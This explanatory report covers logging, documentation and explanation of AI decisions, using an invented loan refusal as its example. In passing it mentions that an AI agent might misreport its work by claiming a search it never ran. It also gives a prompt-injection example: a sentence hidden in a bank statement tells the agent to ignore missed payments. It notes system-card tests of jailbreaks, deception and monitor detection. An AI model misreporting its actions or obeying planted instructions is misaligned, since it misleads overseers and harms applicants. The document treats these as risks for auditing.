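The scoring model does one calculation per application. In an AI agent, a language model chooses a series of actions towards a goal, carries them out through other programs (its tools), and uses the results to decide what to do next. Suppose the lender asks an agent to prepare the whole decision, and the agent has a second agent, called a sub-agent, collect the payment history. A log entry with only the final score would leave out most of what happened.

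ISO/IEC's draft allows for logs that cover handovers between AI systems, and CEN/CENELEC notes that several events can form a causal chain. Neither point settles the format for an agent's actions. Software developers have a more specific tool in OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data and has conventions for generative AI. They represent a task as a *trace*, made up of *spans*. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to a model, the use of a tool or the start of another agent, and normally identifies the span that led to it. A reader can thus rebuild the task as a tree. For the loan it could look like this:

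| Step | Started by | Action | What the log should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan officer | The main agent receives the task | The full instructions, the model version, the officer's identity |
| 2 | Step 1 | A sub-agent starts on the payment history | The task as the main agent worded it; permission to read credit records |
| 3 | Step 2 | The sub-agent searches the credit records | The search terms (a name without a date of birth); the result (three missed payments) |
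| 4 | Step 1 | The main agent calls the scoring model | The inputs, including three missed payments; the score of 40 |
| 5 | Step 1 | The main agent drafts the refusal letter | The draft; permission to write the letter but not to send it |

Someone who saw only step 4 would find nothing wrong. The full trace links the score to the three missed payments, and those payments to a search by name alone, which explains how another person's debts got into the file. The log can show this cause because it was an action, not something inside a model's weights.

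The log should include the instructions, or *prompt*, because they shape what the agent does. The prompt consists of what the officer typed, the developer's standing instructions and any documents the agent reads. All of these enter the model as text, so a sentence hidden in an uploaded bank statement could direct the agent to ignore missed payments. An investigator can discover this only if the log contains the document as the agent received it.

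The system should keep a separate record of permissions, since today's settings do not show what the agent was allowed to do in November. If the agent sent the letter at step 5, the log should show whether someone had given it permission to send letters, whether it got around a restriction, or whether an officer approved this one letter. The ISO/IEC draft has terms for a person taking control of a system and for releasing that control. When an agent works partly alone, these handovers determine who was in charge when the mistake occurred.

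The software that executes an agent's tool calls should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. A language model can report a search that it never ran, so its own summary of its work is weak evidence. ETSI aims for indisputable evidence of which component took part in an action, which is hard to produce without these safeguards.

Agents need more detailed logs, which makes the conflict over volume and privacy worse. An investigator can rerun the scoring model and expect 40, but a language model may choose different words and actions the second time, and the credit agency may have corrected its records in the meantime. The log therefore has to preserve the text and the tool results. OpenTelemetry's conventions advise against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they can be long and sensitive. Developers can turn on recording for this content,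 or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the trace. Under the default settings, the lender could see that a search took place at step 3 but not that the search lacked a date of birth.

Even a complete trace can be hard to use. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, had people mark the agent and step responsible, and tested whether language models could identify them. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the exact step was right in 14.2%. Newer models probably do better, but they will still face the difficulty that a small early mistake may do no visible damage until many steps later, as when a search without a date of birth leads to a refusal letter.

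The trace also does not show why the sub-agent omitted the date of birth. It may include reasoning that the model wrote before running the search, but that reasoning may not describe what led to the search.

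## What belongs in the documentation of an AI system, and what do developers publish?

The log entry for the refusal records the model version as 4.2.1. This helps an investigator only if they can look up which data the developers used to build that version, how they tested it and what they knew about its mistakes. This information belongs in the documentation. Developers have standard formats for it, but they often leave the most important parts empty.

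### From datasheets to system cards

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed borrowing a practice from the electronics industry, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet on its properties and operating limits. A datasheet explains why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is unsuitable for, and who maintains it.

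A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short, structured summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide poor performance for one group. Suppose the lender's model is right about 95% of borrowers, and 5% of borrowers have recently changed banks. The model could be right about only 80% of those who changed banks and 95.8% of the rest.

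Developers of large language models now publish *system cards* with new models, covering the safeguards, tools and access rules around a model as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that are the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. Customers could not learn from a card for the model alone which tasks either product will refuse.

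The technical file for regulators under Annex IV of the EU AI Act adds the evidence behind such summaries.

| Format | Subject | What it adds | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | One dataset | Origin, gaps and unsuitable uses of the data | The repayment records cover only people who received a loan |
| Model card | One trained model | Intended use, results by group, limits | Version 4.2.1 is for consumer loans, not mortgages |
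| System card | The model with its safeguards, tools and access rules | Tests of the product as people use it | What happens between the score of 40 and the refusal letter |
| Technical file | Whatever authorities need to check compliance | Evidence for the claims in the other documents | Signed reports of the tests on version 4.2.1 |

### What a system card of 2026 contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), an example of current practice, reports how the model responds to harmful requests, to *jailbreaks* (prompts that try to get around its safeguards) and to instructions hidden in material that it reads. It also covers health questions, false statements and dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research contributed external evaluations. One test uses a broken search tool to check whether the model deceives users.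 The result would matter to a lender whose agent searches credit records.

OpenAI devotes about a page to the model's data and training, about 23 pages to alignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and about 28 to how well monitors can detect misbehaviour. A company that builds a loan system on the model can therefore learn a good deal about how it behaves in tests but very little about the data it was trained on. Datasheets and model cards gave much more weight to data.

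System cards can contain unwelcome findings. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It also described the new model's results on its standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with its predecessor's. But the developer chooses most of the tests and writes the summary, and readers can't easily find out which results it left out.

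### Documentation that engineering tools can write

People often write documentation last and from memory, so it may describe a slightly different model from the one in use. Three kinds of engineering tool already hold many of the facts that documentation needs. An *experiment tracker* records the settings, code version and test results of each training run. A *data versioning* tool gives every state of a dataset its own identifier, often a hash of the contents. A *model registry* lists finished models with their version numbers and approvals.

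For the lender's model, the tools could work together like this:

1. The developers freeze the training data, and the data tool labels this state D-31.
2. They train the model. The tracker stores the run as number 212, together with the code version, the label D-31 and the results for each group of borrowers.
3. The registry stores the model file and its hash as version 4.2.1, with a link to run 212.
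4. A script copies these facts into a model card. It blocks the release until a person has filled in the intended use and the limitations.
5. Whenever the scoring service starts, it computes the hash of the model file it has loaded and compares it with the one in the registry. If they differ, the card describes some other model, and the service stops.

After retraining, the registry issues version 4.2.2 and the script produces a new card with new figures. Sentences a person wrote for the old card may no longer be true, so the script should mark them as unreviewed until someone checks them.

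Some evidence suggests that automation fills gaps that people leave. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 639 had a section on environmental impact, and in 542 of those the text matched a template from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card. Somebody may have written the section without such a tool on the other 97 cards, or 0.3% of the total. However, a tool can record emissions or error rates without any information about how a lender might misuse a model's score.

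### A card for the loan model

The lender's card might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Item | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.2.1, approved on 2 September 2026 | Model registry |
| Intended use | Consumer loans up to €20,000; not mortgages or business loans | Credit team |
| Inputs | Income, debt ratio, missed payments | Experiment tracker |
| Training data | D-31: 60,000 past loans | Data versioning tool |
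| Results | Right about 95% of borrowers, but only 80% of those who recently changed banks | Experiment tracker |
| Gap in the evidence | Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid | Credit team |
| Limitation | A search for payment records by name alone can return another person's. In a check of 400 such searches, 12 did. Confirm the date of birth before refusing anyone because of missed payments | Complaints team |

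The limitation in the last row would have mattered to the refused applicant if two of the three missed payments belonged to someone with the same name. If they had known about it, the loan officer would have had a reason to check the date of birth before confirming the refusal, and the applicant would have known which mistake to look for.

It is also easy to leave this kind of limitation out of a model card. The model's developers test how well it turns inputs into scores, and they treat "three missed payments" as just an input. The people who know that the records can be wrong work in another department or at the credit agency. The warning would naturally go in a datasheet for the payment records, but a loan officer is unlikely to read that, so somebody has to copy the warning into the model card and preferably onto the screen that shows the score.

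### What the cards on Hugging Face leave out

Hugging Face held 74,970 models in October 2022, when Liang and colleagues collected their data. Only 42.8% had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They looked for keywords to find out which sections each card contained:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
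| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers of popular models wrote fuller cards, but most still left out the limitations. The figures don't measure quality, because a section counted even if it was poor. In a further analysis of topics, only 26.9% of evaluation sections contained performance results. These results were usually averages over a whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had hoped to change.

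The study is now four years old, and many of the models on the site were probably experiments not intended for serious use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 more recent cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, but more than 80% contained nothing on interpretability. The sample is too small and too different from the earlier one to show that practice has improved.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

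The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities, is the best-known measure of what large developers publish. Foundation models are roughly what EU law calls general-purpose models. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns a point for each one on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself (such as its capabilities and risks), and its use after release.

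*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition of the index. Two team members independently judged each of the 13 companies on each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies then saw their draft scores and could clarify or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the information | Average score | Highest score |
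|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies; the researchers for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

In 2025 IBM scored 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. OpenAI scored 35, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The top three sell mainly to other businesses, which have reason to ask questions because they take on some of the risk when they build on a model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published their models' weights but still averaged only 30.

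Much of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and added companies that had never taken part. Companies were also less willing to cooperate, with 74% of those contacted in 2024 agreeing to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's official summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That lowers scores because a company that compiles its own report can disclose information that the researchers couldn't have found. The seven companies that did so in 2025 averaged 54, while the other six averaged 25. For the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only about six points.

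Even so, some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy use and emissions of training. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is also hard to interpret, because companies began compiling their own reports in 2024. The three averages are therefore better evidence that disclosure remains patchy than of any trend. The next edition may show more openness about training data, because Article 53 of the AI Act now requires a public summary of it.

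### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of public information about AI agents. It covers 30 widely used agents and has 45 entries for each, on items such as the underlying model, the approvals a user must give, and safety tests. The index has no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 are empty, which is more than half, compared with about 8% of the other entries.

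Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Customers of most other agents had to rely on documents about the underlying model. Those documents leave out risks that arise from an agent's tools, memory and permissions. In the loan case, a card for the language model could not have shown that the agent searches for payment records without a date of birth.

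The gaps were largest in agents for business use, the products a lender would be most likely to buy. These lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that the supplier and the customer build the final agent together, and that neither can fully see what the other contributed. The supplier doesn't know that the agent will handle loan applications, and the lender can't inspect the model.

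The survey describes the market on 31 December 2025 and relies on public information and correspondence with developers. Some companies may have run tests without publishing them, and only four gave substantive comments on their entries. The system cards for the latest models include more on agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, for example, has sections on hidden instructions and on unintended communication between agents. But such a card covers the developer's own tests, so it doesn't cover the agent that a lender builds with the model.

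### The items most often missing

| Item | Missing for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between training data and test questions | All 13 companies | Wan and colleagues |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of a model's safeguards | All 13 companies | Wan and colleagues |
| Detailed figures on how much people use the model | All 13 companies | Wan and colleagues |
| Environmental impact of building the model | 10 of 13 companies | Wan and colleagues |
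| Results of risk tests, published at release | 9 of 13 companies | Wan and colleagues |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 of 30 agents | Staufer and colleagues |
| Information on safety tests by third parties | 23 of 30 agents | Staufer and colleagues |

A model that has seen the test questions during training can answer them from memory, and its score is then a poor measure of how well it would answer new ones. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but readers cannot know how far to trust those results unless they also know how much the test data overlaps with the training data.

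Developers most readily publish what helps to sell a model or protects them legally. Capability scores attract customers, and terms of use, which all 13 companies publish, limit liability. Details of training data could help copyright holders sue, and poor results on risk tests could help injured customers do the same. Google also argues that figures on computing power would reveal trade secrets to competitors. That may be true of some items, but disclosure has not put IBM, which earned every point for data and computing power, out of business.

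### Does a high score mean that the information is true or useful?

Both indices record what companies disclose but do not audit it. A company could in principle earn a point on the Foundation Model Transparency Index with a precise but false figure for its water use. Companies can also learn what kind of answer the scorers want. In 2025 Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's disclosures followed the samples' format.

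One reply is that outsiders can contradict a company's claim only if it is specific and public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, regularly goes through system cards section by section. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic under one heading of gaslighting its readers about a risk connected with the model's autonomy. Whether or not the accusation is fair, readers can compare it with the card. The index also rewards evidence for some indicators, which require a company to publish the code and prompts that others need to repeat its tests. Only IBM did so for risk tests.

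This reply does not cover claims that outsiders cannot check, such as water use or the pay of data workers. Someone with access to the company's records has to check those. A high score is best read as a sign that a company has made many specific statements, which an auditor or a court could later hold against it.

The objection that much of the information is useless is stronger, and Wan and colleagues partly concede it. In earlier editions, companies earned a point for describing a model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". To earn it in the 2025 edition, they must say which capabilities they specifically optimised for. But stricter wording cannot make an item useful to everyone. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should first ask who will read a disclosure and what decision it might inform. Both work with the Partnership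 on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on disclosure, so they have an interest, but the loan case supports their argument. A refused applicant has no use for the organisation chart of a model's development team, yet disclosing it earns one point on the index, the same as disclosing the results of risk tests.

As with checklists, a total score does not show which items a developer disclosed. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, but Google disclosed ten items that Amazon did not, and Amazon disclosed eight that Google did not.

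Evidence on whether documentation changes what people do is limited. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the second batch, while the comparison group showed no significant change. The cards made no visible difference for the 26 models in the first batch, possibly because the Thanksgiving holiday fell in the weeks that followed. More downloads also do not show that anyone read the limitations described in the cards.

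### When the model changes faster than its card

Developers now replace models so quickly that documentation can be obsolete within months. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and its successor's card on 17 November. Indices lag even further behind. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index appeared in December but scored the models that companies had chosen as their flagships in May.

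OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log where readers can see later corrections. All 13 companies in the index publish a change log for their models. But six of them do not disclose how they number and retire versions, so a customer may struggle to tell which model an old document describes.

New evidence can also make a card outdated even if the model has not changed. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate involved models that earlier cards already covered. Long after releasing version 4.2.1, the lender might similarly learn from complaints that its payment records contain a fault. An automatic script would not add a warning about the fault to the card, so the lender needs someone responsible for updating it and a date for the next review.

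The lender should keep every version of the card, including the dates of any changes, for as long as someone can challenge a score that the model produced. An applicant who disputes a refusal from November needs the card for version 4.2.1, even if the lender has moved on to version 5. An investigator can also use the dates to check whether the lender already knew about the mistaken identities when it refused the loan.

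## How does an explanation module work?

The log shows that version 4.2.1 gave the applicant a score of 40, and the model card describes how the developers built and tested that version, but neither gives the reason for the score. To supply a reason, the lender can either use a model that people can read directly, so that the calculation is also the explanation, or keep an opaque model and add an explanation module that computes a post hoc explanation.

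### Models that need no module

The usual readable model in lending is a scorecard. It divides each input into ranges, assigns points to each range and adds them up. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, write such a model as

F(x) = β₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + …

where β₀ is a starting value and s₁(x₁) is the number of points for the first input. An invented scorecard for the lender, with a starting value of zero, could look like this:

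| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Income | Under €25,000: 10; €25,000 to €50,000: 20; over €50,000: 25 |
| Debt ratio | Under 20%: 30; 20% to 40%: 22; over 40%: 10 |
| Missed payments | None: 29; one: 17; two: 11; three or more: 5 |

The applicant earns more than €50,000, has a debt ratio of 45% and has missed three payments, so the total is 25 + 10 + 5 = 40. Anyone with the card can repeat the sum and see how many points each answer added. A small decision tree is just as easy to read. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed three payments and whether the debt ratio is above 40%. The explanation is the set of answers that led to the refusal.

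These models stay readable only if they stay small. One way to keep them small is to choose the model that minimises

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, the training procedure adds another rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best small model is computationally hard. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. A lender needs this extra time only when it trains the model, whereas an explanation module must run for every applicant.

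*Additive models* are more flexible than scorecards because they replace the points for each input with a smooth curve. Some also add a surface for each pair of inputs, which can make a high debt ratio count more against people who have missed payments. Developers often call these models "glass boxes" because anyone can plot the curves. Koike (2026) objects in *BAM* that popular methods produce surfaces too irregular for practitioners to meaningfully interpret or check against what they know. The number of plots is also a problem, since a model with 30 inputs has 435 possible pairs.

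### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every respect could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the people concerned cannot tell which cases those are.

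Even perfect agreement on the results would not show that the explanation gives the right reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. In the loan case, a simple model based on the applicant's district might reproduce most of the lender's scores even though the lender's model never receives the district.

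Opaque models also make it harder for people to use their own knowledge. A loan officer who learns that the applicant missed the payments during a hospital stay can see on the scorecard how many points are at stake. With an opaque score of 40, the officer would have to guess that number. Input errors are also harder to notice. COMPAS needs more than 130 items per person, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

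The claim that explanations must be wrong applies most clearly to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "with one missed payment, the score would have been 52", can be exactly true even if nobody understands the model. Rudin's other objection still applies, because such a statement can leave out so much that the reader learns little about how the model works.

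### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Many specialists believe that more explainable models are generally less accurate, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, presents the same view. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful items, such as income and missed payments. With a limited set of past cases, many different models are usually nearly equal in accuracy. If that group is large, it probably includes a model that people can understand.

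Rudin's main evidence from lending is a 2018 contest held by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well on these data, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with one. Interpretable models can also improve accuracy in the long run, because developers who understand a model's results can find faults in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1%, while correcting the data helped much more.

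In other results from lending, explainable models are modestly less accurate than opaque ones. These results use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On public data about home-equity credit lines, Georgantas and Richiardi measured 0.801 for an opaque model made of many small decision trees, 0.789 for logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and 0.776 for their own points score. Out of 1,000 such pairs of borrowers, the opaque model would rank about 25 more correctly than the points score. Georgantas and Richiardi tuned the opaque model more thoroughly, so the gap may be smaller in practice. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) summarises an older comparison of 41 methods, which found larger gains of 0.03 to 0.05 for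 models that combine many simpler ones.

Studies across many fields are also divided, but most find small differences:

- Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.
- Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. Neither type of model was consistently better, though neural networks tended to lead on larger datasets and those with more inputs.
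- Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured an average AUC of 0.917 for four kinds of black box, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. None of their datasets concerned lending.
- Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, ran their own additive model on a collection of 300 datasets. It came 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into classes.

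Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes when new cases differ from the training data, as they would if a lender entered a new market. Their model lost less accuracy than a leading tree-based model on 18 of 22 datasets. Two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage, so its size is uncertain.

Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's position, because a company can keep the more accurate black box, and a predictor they built only from its explanations performed almost as well as the additive model. They concede that this does not settle other questions, such as whether people can contest a decision. For a lender whose model has three inputs, a small gain in accuracy hardly seems to justify giving up an explanation that is certain to be correct. With hundreds of inputs, the additive model may lose more accuracy and be much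 harder to read.

Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems the better starting point because it would show how much accuracy the black box adds in each case before anyone decides whether the gain is worth it.

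Nobody can write a useful scorecard of single pixels for images. Rudin and colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, such as a typical blue jay's head, and they report roughly the same accuracy as ordinary networks. Many image models do not work this way and need a module to explain their outputs, as do opaque credit models already in use.

### A simple model around one applicant

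LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the opaque model only in the neighbourhood of one case. For the refused applicant, the module would take four steps:

1. It creates perhaps 1,000 variations of the application by changing the inputs at random.
2. It runs the lender's model on each variation and notes the score.
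3. It gives more weight to variations that are closer to the real application.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to these scores.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a variation, π(z) is its weight, f is the lender's model, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple. The sum covers all the variations.

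In the loan case, LIME might estimate that, for applicants similar to this one, each missed payment lowers the score by 6 points and each percentage point of debt ratio lowers it by 0.8. These numbers are slopes, which measure how much the score changes when an input changes. To turn these slopes into contributions, Selbæk and Hammer multiply each one by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the average debt ratio is 30%, the applicant's 45% contributes 15 × −0.8 = −12 points.

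LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any type of model, even one that the lender rents and cannot inspect. Its explanation is reliable only for applications close to the one being explained. According to the slope, an applicant with no missed payments would score 40 + 3 × 6 = 58, but the lender's model might give 64 because the first missed payment lowers the score more than later ones do. The slopes also depend on how the developer defines "near" and on the random variations, so running LIME twice may give different slopes.

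### How Shapley values divide up the 20 points

Shapley values instead measure how much each input contributed to the gap between the applicant's 40 and the average of 60. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used them to build the explanation method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which treats a model's inputs as the participants.

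The module first calculates the expected score given only some of an applicant's inputs. It fills in the other inputs with values from a sample of other applicants, runs the model on each combination and averages the results.

| What the module knows about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Income | 66 |
| Debt ratio | 52 |
| Missed payments | 48 |
| Income and debt ratio | 60 |
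| Income and missed payments | 52 |
| Debt ratio and missed payments | 36 |
| All three | 40 |

The effect of an input depends on which inputs the module has already added. Adding the debt ratio first lowers the expected score by 8 points (from 60 to 52), but adding it after the missed payments lowers the score by 12 (from 48 to 36). The lender's model evidently penalises a high debt ratio more when the applicant has missed payments. Any single order would favour some inputs over others, so the method averages each input's effect over all possible orders.

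| Order in which the module learns the inputs | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt ratio, missed payments | +6 | −6 | −20 |
| Income, missed payments, debt ratio | +6 | −12 | −14 |
| Debt ratio, income, missed payments | +8 | −8 | −20 |
| Debt ratio, missed payments, income | +4 | −8 | −16 |
| Missed payments, income, debt ratio | +4 | −12 | −12 |
| Missed payments, debt ratio, income | +4 | −12 | −12 |
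| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+5.33** | **−9.67** | **−15.67** |

The three values add up to −20, which is exactly the gap between 60 and 40. The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where p is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs that does not include i, |S| is the number of inputs in that group, and v(S) is the expected score when the module knows only S. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

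Each further input doubles the number of groups, so the module needs the eight expected scores in the first table for three inputs but would need more than a billion for 30. Modules therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of groups. For models made of decision trees, a faster method called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees, but it needs access to the trees as well as the scores.

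The result also depends on whom the module compares the applicant with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a declined applicant whose leading factor changed to heavy use of available credit when the comparison group became successful applicants with more similar payment histories. The applicant's record and the model stayed the same. If a lender compared an applicant who had missed three payments only with others who had also missed three, the missed payments would contribute nothing. A lender should choose the comparison group in advance and state it, since it could otherwise pick the group that produces the most convenient reason.

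Shapley values are easy to misread as predictions. The first table gives an expected score of 52 when the module is given the income and the missed payments but not the debt ratio, so with other people's debt ratios this applicant would on average have passed. But because the debt ratio contributed −9.67, a reader might add 9.67 to 40, get 49.67, and wrongly conclude that the applicant would have failed even with an ordinary debt ratio.

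### What would have had to be different

To find out what would have changed the decision, the module can search for a *counterfactual explanation*, the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this in 2018 as a way to explain decisions without opening the black box. Their method looks for a changed application x′ that minimises

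λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the new score f(x′) is from the target y′, which is 50 here, and the second measures how far x′ is from the real application x. The search increases λ until the new score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by a measure of how much that input varies in the data, so that changes in income and missed payments are comparable.

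For the refused applicant, the module could start by changing the number of missed payments. Reducing it from three to two would raise the score to 46, which is still a refusal. Reducing it to one would raise the score to 52, and the lender would grant the loan. The score doesn't land exactly on 50 because missed payments come in whole numbers.

The search needs only the model's outputs, but it is faster if the module also has data on how small changes to the inputs affect the score. A few dozen runs of the model might be enough for three inputs, but a model with many inputs may need thousands.

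There is usually more than one counterfactual. If the applicant had missed three payments but had a debt ratio of 32% instead of 45%, the score might also just reach 50. Rudin points out that the most useful counterfactual is the one easiest for that person to achieve, but the lender does not know which one that is. One applicant could pay off debts quickly, while another would find it easier to get a better-paid job, and either may be harder than expected. The lender can partly solve this by offering several options and excluding impossible ones, such as becoming younger. It should also say how long an option remains valid, because a debt ratio of 32% may no longer be enough once the lender has retrained the model.

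### Maps of an image

Suppose the lender also uses a neural network to detect forged payslips in scanned images. A list of contributions from 150,000 separate colour values would be useless, but a picture of them might help. A basic *gradient map*, of the kind that Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman described in 2013, gives each pixel i the value

Mᵢ = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

S is the network's score for "forged" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The value shows how much the score would change if that pixel's brightness changed slightly. The module colours the pixels with the highest values, and the officer might see that they lie around the salary figure.

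The module computes all these values by running the network once forwards and once backwards. Training uses the same backward calculation to work out how to adjust the weights, but the module applies it to the pixels to produce the map. The module therefore needs access to the network's inner workings. The method doesn't suit models made of decision trees, because their scores change in steps and a tiny change to an input usually has no effect.

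A gradient map shows which parts of an image the network's output is sensitive to, but not how the network uses them. The salary figure might look suspicious because of its font, its alignment or a coffee stain, and the map could be the same in all three cases. Rudin shows similar maps for a photo of a husky, where the evidence for "husky" looks almost the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". A developer who sees only the map for the correct answer may easily take it as proof that the network has learned to recognize huskies. ETSI mentions a more advanced method for images, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the parts of each layer until it reaches the pixels.

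| Method | Question it answers | What it needs from the model | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | How does the score react to changes near this application? | Outputs | Often about 1,000 runs |
| Shapley values | How much did each input contribute to the gap from the average? | Outputs; the trees themselves for TreeSHAP | Doubles with each input unless the module estimates |
| Counterfactual | What change would have led to approval? | Outputs | Dozens to thousands of runs, depending on the search |
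| Gradient map | To which pixels is the result most sensitive? | Access to the network's inner workings | One run forwards and one backwards |

### Two explanations of one refusal

The loan officer can use the Shapley values to decide what to check before confirming the refusal. The missed payments counted most against the applicant, so it makes sense to check first whether they belong to this person. An auditor can collect the values for thousands of refusals and see whether any input has more influence than it should under the lender's policy. In the United States, the lender could also use the values to select the principal reasons it must give for a refusal, if the comparison group is suitable.

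The applicant can do little with "−15.67", because it makes sense only relative to an average that most people have never seen. It is more useful to tell them, "With one missed payment instead of three, you would have received the loan." If two of the three missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, the applicant knows from this that the mistake decided the case and that correcting it should reverse the decision.

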